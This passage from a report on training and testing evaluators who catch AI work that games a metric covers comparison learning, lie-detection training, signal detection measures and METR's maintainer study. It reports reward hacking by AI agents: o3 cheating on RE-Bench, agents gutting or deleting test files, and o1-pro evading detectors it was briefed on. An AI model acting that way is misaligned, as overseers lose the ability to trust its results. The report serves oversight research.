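- **Feedback** shows learners how their judgements compare with a better-informed one. Sadler later warned against assuming that students will know what to do with it, which is a reason to explain a correct verdict instead of merely announcing it.

Rubrics may help beginners more than experts. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from lists of the features visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. The lists were accurate but included irrelevant features. Trainee doctors did better when they read the list first, probably because it drew their attention to features they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they examined the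 photograph in their usual way. An organisation might therefore give new evaluators a checklist and let experienced ones look at the work before consulting it.

### Comparing examples or applying criteria

Learners can study examples one at a time against a list of criteria, or compare two and decide which is better. Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2018), in *Applying Criteria to Examples or Learning by Comparison*, tested both approaches on 40 business students in Flanders. The students spent 30 minutes judging essays from the previous year, which ranged from very poor to very good. Half scored each essay from 0 to 6 on four sets of criteria. The other half chose the better essay in each pair, and could consult the same criteria but did not have to score them. All the students then had up to 90 minutes to write an essay of their own.

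| | Applying criteria (20 students) | Comparing pairs (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 5.6 minutes for one essay | 2.9 minutes for a pair |
| Typical amount judged | 5 of the 10 essays | 10 pairs |
| Reliability of the judgements | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Criticisms that mentioned content or structure | 57% | 76% |
| Criticisms that mentioned grammar | 32% | 13% |
| Criticisms that mentioned vocabulary | 31% | 10% |

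Comparing essays was faster and not noticeably less reliable, since the two groups' rankings had a correlation of 0.87. It also directed students' criticism towards the larger faults. That could matter for gamed metrics, where a solution that defeats the purpose usually looks fine on the surface. Teachers seem to respond to comparison similarly. In *When teachers compare argumentative texts* (Lesterhuis, 2018), teachers based most of their decisions between texts on organisation and argument.

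The evidence that comparison makes people better at the task itself is weaker. When nine separate assessors compared the students' own essays, the comparison group's essays scored 0.40 standard deviations higher. With so few students, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). Bouwer and colleagues calculate that a proper test would need at least 98 students in each group. The study could not measure how much the examples themselves helped, because everyone in it saw examples. Students in the comparison group said they missed knowing whether they had chosen correctly.

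Other studies of learning by comparison have had mixed results. Bouwer and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who compared X-rays of diseased and healthy patients later did better on a diagnosis test than students who saw only X-rays of diseased patients. But Mombaers et al., in *Learning from compa(i)ring exemplars*, taught 77 secondary-school pupils about argumentative texts and found that comparing examples did not seem to increase their knowledge more than studying examples one after another. Evaluators also need practice at judging a single solution against the goal, because if both solutions in a pair exploit the metric, the better one is still a failure.

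Education researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, Bearman and colleagues (2024) suggest that students check AI answers against trusted sources, compare several AI answers with their own work, and ask an AI to assess their judgements so that they can argue with its assessment. They cite a survey of 1,250 British students in which about a third did not know how often AI tools produced invented information. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence that these exercises work. It also warns that people who understand a subject poorly are the most likely to accept a plausible but unsuitable answer, a danger that applies to any evaluator.

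### What lie-detection training achieves

Some gamed solutions involve deliberate concealment, and psychologists have long tested whether people can recognise lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so the rate of false approvals (lies accepted as true) was 53% and the rate of false alarms (truths judged to be lies) was 39%.

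Training helps somewhat. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, analysed 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised overall accuracy at telling lies from truths by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people if scores follow a normal distribution. Accuracy on lies rose by 0.42 standard deviations, while accuracy on truths barely changed. The true gain may be smaller, since effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones.

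The benefit of training depended considerably on what it covered. Programmes that taught people to examine the content of a statement, such as its detail and logical structure, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations. Programmes about gestures and tone of voice improved it by 0.28. Telling people whether they had been right, without teaching them any cues, improved it by 0.19, though only four studies tested this. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect. For evaluators, the nearest equivalent of content training is to teach them to examine what a solution does and pay less attention to how confidently it is presented.

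Hauch and colleagues also found that training people to look for signs of truth improved their accuracy on truthful statements, but not on lies. People seem to get better mainly at recognising what their training describes. An evaluator who studies only gamed solutions may therefore learn to suspect everything, so she could catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Her training should also cover plenty of sound solutions, including some as odd as AlphaGo's Move 37.

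The people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis detected lies with low accuracy, but they judged statements in real time. Evaluators of finished work may do better because they can run a program, check a proof or look up a source. However, training them to detect deceit will not help them find divergences that involve no lie, such as honest memorisation.

### Why recognising AI text is a different skill

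People do far better at a related task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people whether non-fiction articles were written by a human or an AI model. Each human article had an AI counterpart with the same title and subtitle. On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet their confidence averaged 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged only 3 or 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles those five judged, their majority vote was wrong once.

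The researchers gave the evaluators no training or feedback. They had found one very accurate person among their first five recruits, so they looked for four more with a similar background, and all four did well too. This suggests that the right kind of experience can help predict who will be an accurate evaluator, at least on a small scale.

The result probably fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even though the experiment gave the evaluators no feedback. The AI models in the study, all from 2024, overused certain words and sentence patterns, so there were valid cues. People who write with a chatbot every day know which passages came from it, so their ordinary work probably gave them feedback.

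The cues could also fail suddenly. One of the five experts caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. In the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the experts' clues and told it to avoid them, and this expert caught none. The expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used both. The group's majority vote still missed only one article in the two o1-pro batches, largely because the other experts looked at different things, such as the quotations or the flow of the argument.

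However accurately these experts recognise AI work, they are not judging its quality, and an AI system can produce both good and bad work. All 200 of the Aletheia solutions with clear verdicts came from an AI, so a perfect detector of AI work would have flagged every one, including the 13 that correctly answered the intended question. It would have had a false approval rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%.

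The cues also differ. An AI model's stylistic habits can show up in any sentence of an article, giving readers many chances to notice them, while a failed purpose may depend on one missing condition, as with Erdős-75, where the proof itself was flawless. Russell and colleagues did not study whether the articles were factually accurate, and accuracy did not seem to be an important clue for their experts. The researchers also knew the right answers because they had generated the AI articles themselves, whereas to judge whether a purpose has failed, somebody first has to establish what it was.

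### A training schedule

The schedule below combines these findings. None of the experiments behind it involved looking for gamed metrics, so every step is untested for this use. The right-hand column lists the closest evidence and marks the steps with no trial even on a related task.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Recruit people who know the field and often use the optimising system. Keep those who do well on a trial set with known answers. | Russell and colleagues found that experience predicted accuracy, but at recognising AI text |
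| 2. Spend well over 20 minutes teaching the goal, its unwritten conventions and the features of a solution that matter. Give beginners a checklist. | Hauch and colleagues on lie detection; the study of skin diagnosis |
| 3. Show a sound solution beside one that games the metric on the same task. Ask which serves the goal and why, then explain the answer. | Mixed: Bouwer and colleagues found better-directed criticism, but Mombaers et al. found no extra learning |
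| 4. Move to single solutions, both sound and faulty. Have evaluators write down a verdict and a reason before they see the reference answer. | Kahneman and Klein's conditions; feedback without taught cues had only a small effect on lie detection |
| 5. Let evaluators discuss their disagreements after each has recorded a verdict. | Tai and colleagues recommend peer assessment; no trial of this step |
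| 6. Question the best evaluators about particular cases and teach the cues they reveal. | Researchers built a course for neonatal nurses this way; Kahneman and Klein give no figures for its effect |
| 7. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new cases whenever the optimising system changes. | One of Russell and colleagues' experts failed on a newer model; no trial of retraining |

Klein's "premortem" could be useful alongside step 4. A project team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People can think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain. An evaluator could imagine that a good-looking solution later turned out to be worthless, and list possible reasons. Nobody in these studies tried this on finished work, and it could raise false alarms, so she should check each reason before using it to reject a solution.

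Cases with trustworthy answers are the hardest part of the schedule to supply. The answers have to come from something other than the metric, or the training will teach evaluators to repeat the metric's mistakes. Past failures are a good source. The 50 Aletheia proofs that were correct but answered the wrong question would make excellent material for training mathematicians, because somebody has already worked out how each one missed the intended question. Where real cases are rare, trainers can build artificial ones, just as flight simulators let pilots practise for emergencies that most of them will never meet.

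## Testing whether the evaluators can do it

Trained evaluators may still be bad at the job. A sponsor can test them on solutions whose faults she already knows. She needs new cases, because evaluators may remember the answers to cases they saw in training. She can use the results to estimate how many faults the evaluators are likely to miss and how much sound work they will delay.

### Building the test

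Every solution shown to the evaluators should pass the metric, since their job is to catch what the metric misses. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) sorted programs in a way that helps in choosing these solutions. They ran each program against an incomplete set of tests, which served as the metric, and a complete set, which stood in for the goal.

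| Kind of program | Score on the incomplete tests | Score on the complete tests | Use in a test of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 80% or more | 80% or more | A sound item |
| Narrow | 80% or more | Between 10% and 80% | Decide beforehand whether it counts as faulty |
| Hack | 80% or more | Below 10% | A faulty item |
| Ordinary failure | Below 80% | Any | Leave out, because the metric already catches it |

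If real faults are scarce, the sponsor can plant some. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment on reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Researchers inserted nine major errors and five minor ones into each of three papers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the researchers also removed the authors' names and other identifying details.

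*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* shows how to make such items. Its researchers put ten errors, based on a set curriculum in statistics and research methods, into each of five published papers. They chose papers several years old so that the trainee doctors taking part were unlikely to have read them. Planted errors only cover faults that somebody thought of, and an optimising system may find others, so the test should also include real past failures.

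It is just as important to include sound solutions in the test. All the papers in the BMJ experiment were faulty, so it cannot show how often the same reviewers would have objected to a good one. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built a test set of 517 records of AI coding sessions, 249 of which contain no hack. They designed the harmless records to resemble a particular kind of hack, so that a reader has to think before clearing them. An evaluator who flags anything unusual will wrongly flag these records.

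The sponsor should hide where each solution came from, and include both AI and human work among the faulty solutions and among the sound ones. Otherwise an evaluator could score well just by recognising AI work. A similar problem arises when some tasks are easier to cheat on than others. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, a study of automatic monitors for AI-written code, deal with this by comparing honest attempts and shortcuts on the same programming problem.

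For each item, the evaluator records her verdict, her confidence, the time she took and her reason. The sponsor can use the confidence ratings to work out what would have happened if she had been more willing to flag, by counting her hesitant acceptances as flags. The times show whether she had longer in the test than she will have at work. The reasons show whether she found the fault or was just suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "right-reason hit" when the evaluator names the requirement that the solution broke.

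A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often an evaluator catches faults. If she catches 14 of 20 faulty items, her true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 90%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%. If only 5% of real solutions are faulty, the sponsor would need 2,000 solutions to get 100 faulty ones. A test in which perhaps half the items are faulty would be more practical, although evaluators may look less carefully in real work, where faults are rarer.

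### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates an evaluator's sensitivity from her threshold, both of which affect her results. Suppose each solution makes her suspicious to some degree. Faulty solutions usually make her more suspicious than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is how far apart the groups are in the suspicion they arouse, and her threshold is how suspicious she has to be before she flags a solution.

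*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the usual formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the evaluator's sensitivity and c is her threshold. The hit rate is the share of faulty solutions she flags, or 100% minus her false approval rate. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An evaluator who flags 84% of faulty solutions and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means she does no better than guessing. Her c is negative if she flags solutions readily and positive if she is reluctant to. The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty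 and sound solutions.

For scale, the research on training found a d′ of about 0.2 for untrained people judging truths and lies, and about 3.3 for frequent ChatGPT users picking out AI-written articles.

A perfect score can't be used directly because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, and does the same for false alarms and fault-free items. An evaluator who catches 10 faults out of 10 then gets a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%.

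Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, depends on both an evaluator's sensitivity and their threshold for flagging. Suppose two evaluators take a test in which half the solutions are faulty. The first catches 90% of the faults but flags 50% of the sound work. The second catches 50% of the faults and flags 10% of the sound work. Both are right 70% of the time, and they are equally good at telling faulty work from sound work, with a d′ of about 1.3, but the second misses five times as many faults. The sponsor should therefore talk to them about when to flag before she pays for more training.

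Chen and colleagues found a large shift of this kind in an experiment with AI models as evaluators. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, and the experimenters varied how thoroughly each recommendation described its own checking. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors regardless of the description, and they named the right requirement in 98% of those catches. But in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% with no description to 96% with a detailed one. Two of the five models barely changed. The evidence of each error was in view, so the experiment does not show how the models would handle concealed errors.

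The amount of evidence people require before making a judgement can change too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of people who use AI advice usually report their accuracy and how often they agree with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether the advice has changed this threshold.

### When most solutions are sound

The base rate, or the share of solutions that are faulty, strongly affects how likely a flagged solution is to be faulty. Suppose 1,000 solutions have passed the metric, 50 of them (5%) are faulty, and the evaluators catch 70% of the faulty ones. The table shows the results for false alarm rates of 32% and 5%. The higher rate is realistic, since software maintainers in a study described below rejected 32% of patches their projects had already accepted.

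| | 32% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions flagged, out of 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Sound solutions flagged, out of 950 | 304 | About 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 42% |
| Share of accepted solutions that are faulty | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Raw accuracy | 68% | 94% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Somebody has to re-examine about ten flagged solutions to find one real fault at the higher false alarm rate, compared with between two and three at the lower rate. Both reviews reduce the share of accepted solutions that are faulty, which was 5% before review.

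The accuracy figures are misleading here. A person who approved all 1,000 solutions without reading them would be right 95% of the time, which beats even the more sensitive evaluators. The share of flags that are right is also misleading if it comes from a test with a different base rate. In a test where half the items were faulty, 69% of flags from the evaluators with a 32% false alarm rate would be right. In real use, where 5% of solutions are faulty, that figure would drop to 10% even if they judged just as well. The hit rate and false alarm rate are more useful to report, because a sponsor can combine them with her own base rate.

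Where an evaluator should set her threshold depends on the base rate and on what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for this. If correct verdicts carry no special reward, it reduces to

β = (sound solutions / faulty solutions) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault)

An evaluator should flag a solution when what she sees in it is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty solution as from a sound one. With a 5% base rate, the first ratio is 19. If both mistakes are equally harmful, β is also 19, and an evaluator with a d′ of 1 should flag almost nothing. She would catch fewer than 1% of the faults, so the review would hardly be worth running. If a missed fault does about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold gives her a hit rate of about 70% and a false alarm rate of about 32%. The evaluators who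 looked wasteful in the table could therefore be doing what their employer needs.

### METR's study of software maintainers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in March 2026 that used many of these methods with working experts. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and an automatic grader tests it. METR wanted to know how often a patch that passes would also satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

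The study recruited four active maintainers, two from the scikit-learn project and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench problems. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any refusal. They also recorded how close the patch was to being acceptable, how long the review took and how confident they were.

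The main analysis assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 problems, and found only one problem where a valid patch had failed the tests.

As known-good controls, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their code. METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people but not which ones, and it didn't mention that the human patches had already been merged. It removed stray debugging files that might have counted against the AI models. It also handed out the work in batches that never included the same problem twice, and later found no sign that the order had affected the verdicts. The blinding was still imperfect, because a maintainer might remember an old patch or recognise an AI model's style.

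The maintainers accepted only 68% of the controls. METR used this figure to adjust the results for AI patches:

adjusted rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of controls accepted

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points (standard error 2.7) below the share of patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

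The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept bad patches. METR could not check this because it planted no faults, and its controls show only how often maintainers refuse good patches. If the assumption holds, an acceptance rate of 34% means that half the patches are good. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the same rate means that only 41% are good. The adjusted rate could also be too low, if maintainers recognised a model's style, distrusted it, and so refused more than 32% of its good patches. The BMJ experiment has the opposite gap, since it measured missed errors but included no sound papers. A full test would include both sound and faulty work.

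METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), but this could be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. The size of the gap is therefore much better established than any change in it.

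The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore whether a patch included adequate tests. The AI models had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

### Failed goals and matters of taste

The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches differ in how much they reveal about the metric.

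| Reason for refusal | Does it show a failed goal? |
|---|---|
| The patch doesn't fix the reported problem, or has bugs | Yes. It passed the tests without doing what they were meant to check |
| The patch breaks other code | Yes. Nobody wants a repair that damages the rest of the program, even if the problem report doesn't mention this |
| The code is poor quality | Sometimes. Code that is hard to maintain will cost the project later, but a different choice of style may not |
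| Other, with no recorded category | Impossible to tell |

The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the problem. This is the study's clearest evidence of divergence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

Taste clearly had some influence, since the maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had accepted. They rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections must have been over final details. To test whether such details explained the whole gap, METR counted any patch rated more than 80% of the way there as a success. The results hardly changed, with scores still about half what the tests suggested, so final details are unlikely to be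 the main explanation.

Whether a refusal over quality is a mistake depends partly on whether anybody wrote the standard down. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts refusing work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and says the evaluator should instead raise the matter with whoever is responsible for the decision. This protects people from being marked down for breaking rules they could not have known. But it would be too strict for a review meant to find divergence, because solutions that game the metric often ignore a requirement that nobody thought to write down. A sponsor could let evaluators query a solution, instead of accepting or refusing it, and say which unwritten requirement it seems to break.

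Another way to distinguish a maintainer's taste from a real failure in a patch is to show the same patch to two maintainers and see whether they object to the same thing. METR could have done this with its two scikit-learn maintainers, but it divided the patches between them, so the study has no measure of how much they agree.

The results of METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) are much harder to interpret because the study had no controls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and METR's own researchers reviewed 15 of the resulting patches.

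| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | METR researchers | Four active maintainers |
| AI patches reviewed | 15, from one model | 296, from five models |
| Known-good controls | None | 47 |
| Source of patches hidden | No | Yes |
| Typical size of the human solution | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
| Patches that passed the tests | None of 4 was ready to merge | Roughly half would be merged, after adjustment |

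All four patches that passed the tests in August 2025 lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Three of the four met the goal of fixing the problem, but none met the goal of being ready to merge immediately. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each patch, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do the original tasks. Both projects have high standards, so these requirements probably reflect more than personal taste. But the researchers did not review any human patches in the same way, and the March study suggests that they might have rejected some of those too.

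### What agreement between evaluators shows

When two evaluators give the same verdict, it is tempting to conclude that they are right. But some agreement happens by chance, especially when faults are rare. If two people each flag 5% of solutions at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both accept nearly everything. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

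κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the two random evaluators would score 0.

Kappa can reveal disagreement that a high percentage of agreement hides. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) had two AI models judge whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, with a kappa of 0.87. On one task, where cheating was rarer, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other flagged 21.0%, and kappa was only 0.52. Those figures imply that the judges still agreed on about 87% of that task's runs, a percentage that obscures how often they disagreed about which runs involved cheating.

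Evaluators with a high kappa can still be wrong. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three AI models best at finding reward hacks agreed with one another on 90.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. But the highest score was 63%, where 100% means finding every hack with no false alarms. All three flagged the same harmless session in only 3.5% of cases, so most of their shared mistakes were probably hacks that they all missed. Similar training may have given them similar blind spots, and the same could happen to human evaluators who all learned from one teacher or one set of examples.

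Agreement figures also cover only the items that somebody judged. Jiang and colleagues used an AI model to label coding attempts as honest or not. At first they sent it only attempts that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and left out very short solutions. They then took a random sample of 1,000 attempts that the AI had never judged, and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution. Agreement between two judges on the selected attempts, however high, would not have revealed these shortcuts. The team then labelled the missed types in full, which added 8,413 shortcuts to the collection.

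A person from outside the team then labelled 305 attempts without seeing the AI's answers. The person and the AI agreed on whether there was a shortcut in 97% of attempts, with a kappa of 0.94, but chose the same category of shortcut in only 78.5% of cases. Only two of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut were clear mistakes by the AI. In five others, the agent had made the test file invalid or changed its expected results, and the person did not count this as a shortcut. Those five disagreements are about what "shortcut" means, so a clearer definition would help more than a better evaluator. The person also used an AI model to help read the code, so the check is less independent than one might assume from the kappa.

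### The problem of the reference answer

All these measures depend on a reference answer, the verdict that counts as true, which usually comes from other people. *OSReward* (2026), a test set for judging AI agents that operate computers, shows how careful people can be in producing reference answers. Six graduate students first used the applications. Three of them then independently watched a step-by-step replay of each attempt and wrote a verdict and their reasoning. Experienced researchers made the final decision when the three disagreed. The process took about 800 hours.

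This care reduces individual slips, but it cannot reveal a fault that no one in the group can see. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had three experts label 2,156 training episodes from games and other simulated tasks, and report a kappa of 0.847. This shows that experts can apply a definition of reward hacking consistently, but not that they found all the hacking. If all three overlooked a subtle exploit, kappa would stay high, and any detector that noticed the exploit would be marked as raising a false alarm. The study's main results, that its automatic detectors find 81.7% of hacks and that 78.4% of their flags are right, both depend on the experts' labels being correct.

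It was also too expensive to have experts review the other 13,091 episodes, so Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking if at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular, and they do not use those episodes to measure the detectors' accuracy.

Building the fault into the task reduces this dependence on opinion. In each of their tasks, Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut that raises the score on public data but is useless on hidden data, which the agent never sees. A large drop in score on the hidden data is therefore good evidence of cheating. In the task that scored agents on accuracy, runs that the AI judges had labelled as hacks typically lost 25 percentage points on the hidden data, while the others lost about half a point. The judges had seen the hidden scores before deciding, so Prasad and colleagues rightly call this result "a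 coherence check rather than independent validation". A test of human evaluators would need to hide these scores from them until they had given their verdicts.

Researchers who build faults into test cases on purpose may still be wrong about which cases contain them. In one project, researchers had an AI model write 8,993 scenarios for studying reward hacking, some with an opportunity to cheat and some without. They asked two human contractors to check 50 of them. All 25 scenarios meant to allow cheating did. Of the 25 meant not to, only 17 were clean, 5 were ambiguous and 3 allowed it. Each scenario also came with code to judge whether an AI's response was a hack, and the contractors found a major error in that code in 7 of the 50.

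The check is good evidence that the "clean" labels were less reliable than the others, but 25 scenarios of each kind are too few to estimate error rates precisely. The contractors divided the scenarios between them, so there is also no way to tell how often they would have disagreed.

When faulty items are mislabelled as sound, a good evaluator can appear to raise too many false alarms. Suppose 3 out of every 25 solutions labelled sound in a test are actually faulty. An evaluator who catches 70% of faults and flags 5% of sound work would flag about 13% of the solutions labelled sound, more than twice her true false alarm rate. Before blaming her, the sponsor should reread the items that she flagged with high confidence and a specific reason.

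It also helps to take reference answers from sources that are likely to go wrong in different ways, such as planted faults, a fuller set of tests, later results in real use, and experts who had no part in writing the task. No single source is enough, because a fuller set of tests can contain errors and outside experts may have had the same training as the evaluators. With Erdős-75, for example, if the DeepMind team had put the AI's proof into a test as a sound item before consulting outside experts, an evaluator who knew what Erdős had meant would have lost marks for flagging it.

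## Carrying out the review: what to look at and for how long

An evaluator who does well on a test still has to decide how to review real work. She can read only the finished solution or the full trajectory, and judge it by itself or beside other attempts. She can give one overall verdict or score several qualities separately, work alone or on a panel, and spend minutes or days. These choices affect which faults she can find and how much time and money the review takes.

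### What people find when they read AI agents' work

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes a search for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30% of runs, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, which made it easier to bypass.

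On RE-Bench, METR's staff started with runs that had abnormally high scores. When they found cheating on a task, they read every run of that task and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left ordinary scores. High scores couldn't reveal cheating on HCAST, where scores are capped at 1 and a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest success, so METR used another AI model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked the flagged runs by hand.

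METR also tried both methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search for high scores found three real hacks and the AI monitor found four, with two on both lists. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have failed to catch. If the two methods miss hacks independently of each other, the estimated total is

3 × 4 / 2 = 6

The two lists contain five different hacks between them, so both methods probably missed about one more. Five cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the true total could be higher if some hacks are hard to find by any method. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

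Some hacks were easy to confirm because the model had openly described its strategy. Others required a reviewer who knew the task and read the code carefully. METR warns that it may lose confidence in its own manual reviews as models improve.

### Whose intent counts

METR's reviewers also had trouble deciding what to count. On one task, agents often wrote code to read the answers to some contest questions, wrongly assuming that they had them. This gained them nothing, but METR counted it as reward hacking because it looked like a habit that the model had picked up by cheating in training.

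In late 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published guidance that simplifies many such decisions. When people are measuring what an AI system can do, the guidance asks reviewers to judge whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the task stated no rule against it and regardless of whether the model knew better. For example, Scale AI caught models looking up test answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked a website that hosted many of the tests. The original scores overstated the models' ability whether or not the models understood that searching was wrong. Accepting such scores would also disadvantage models that solved the tasks as intended.

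By this reasoning, the failed search for contest answers would not invalidate a score, though it would still be worth reporting. A model's understanding matters when deciding how far to trust it. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. A reviewer can reject a result without such an answer, but she has to know what the evaluator intended, which is another reason to write the goal down in advance.

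### The finished work or the full record

Reading only the finished work is quicker, and it can be enough when the fault is visible there. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested how well finished programs reveal cheating. They gave 154 hard programming problems to coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but up to ten per problem were hidden. People then reviewed 27 cases, most of which automatic checks had flagged.

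Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, as one would expect from a program written only to pass the visible ones. On inspection, seven were reward hacks and three were rules of thumb that worked only for some inputs, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. In three other cases, Anthropic's agent wrote a rule of thumb that passed both the visible and hidden tests because they covered the problem poorly.

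Even the code can mislead a reviewer who lacks background. One program calculated the right number but seemed to be cheating, because it then compared its result with a list of known answers and printed the one that matched. It used the list only for formatting, since the tests arbitrarily required a different number of decimal places for each answer.

Other behaviour cannot be seen in the finished program. Google's agent deleted the test script at least five times after its program had passed. The programs were correct, so a person reading only those would have found nothing wrong. Gabor and colleagues counted the deletions as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, because they did not affect the result. They checked only a sample of the programs that nothing had flagged, so the study cannot show how many hacks went undetected.

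In Prasad and colleagues' BaitBench study of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the two AI judges agreed that 681 runs were hacks. At least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the submitted code in 409 of these runs (60%), and neither did in the other 272.

The trajectory mattered most on a task where the correct labels came from coin flips, so no legitimate method could reliably score above 50%. But an agent can try many models, check each against the public score and keep whichever happens to fit best. The program it submits may look ordinary, and only the history of attempts shows how it was chosen. Both judges found hacking in 41 runs of this task and based all 41 verdicts on the trajectory. The steps they cited typically covered about half of the record, so a reviewer who sampled a few steps could easily miss the pattern.

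Prasad and colleagues caution that their judges were AI models, so the figures do not measure how likely a person is to notice an exploit. The judges also saw scores on hidden data, which a reviewer may not have. People labelled 31 of the runs, mostly difficult ones, and each judge matched the human verdict in 19 of the 25 cases where all the verdicts were clear.

Trajectories can mislead reviewers too. Deshpande and colleagues found that AI models reviewing TRACE, their test set of coding records, often missed hacks because the user in the record had accepted the work. The models were also too lenient when the agent had been open about its shortcut. People might make the same mistakes. A sensible precaution is to judge the finished work before reading what the agent and the user said about it, though none of these studies tested this.

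### Slow review by experts: First Proof

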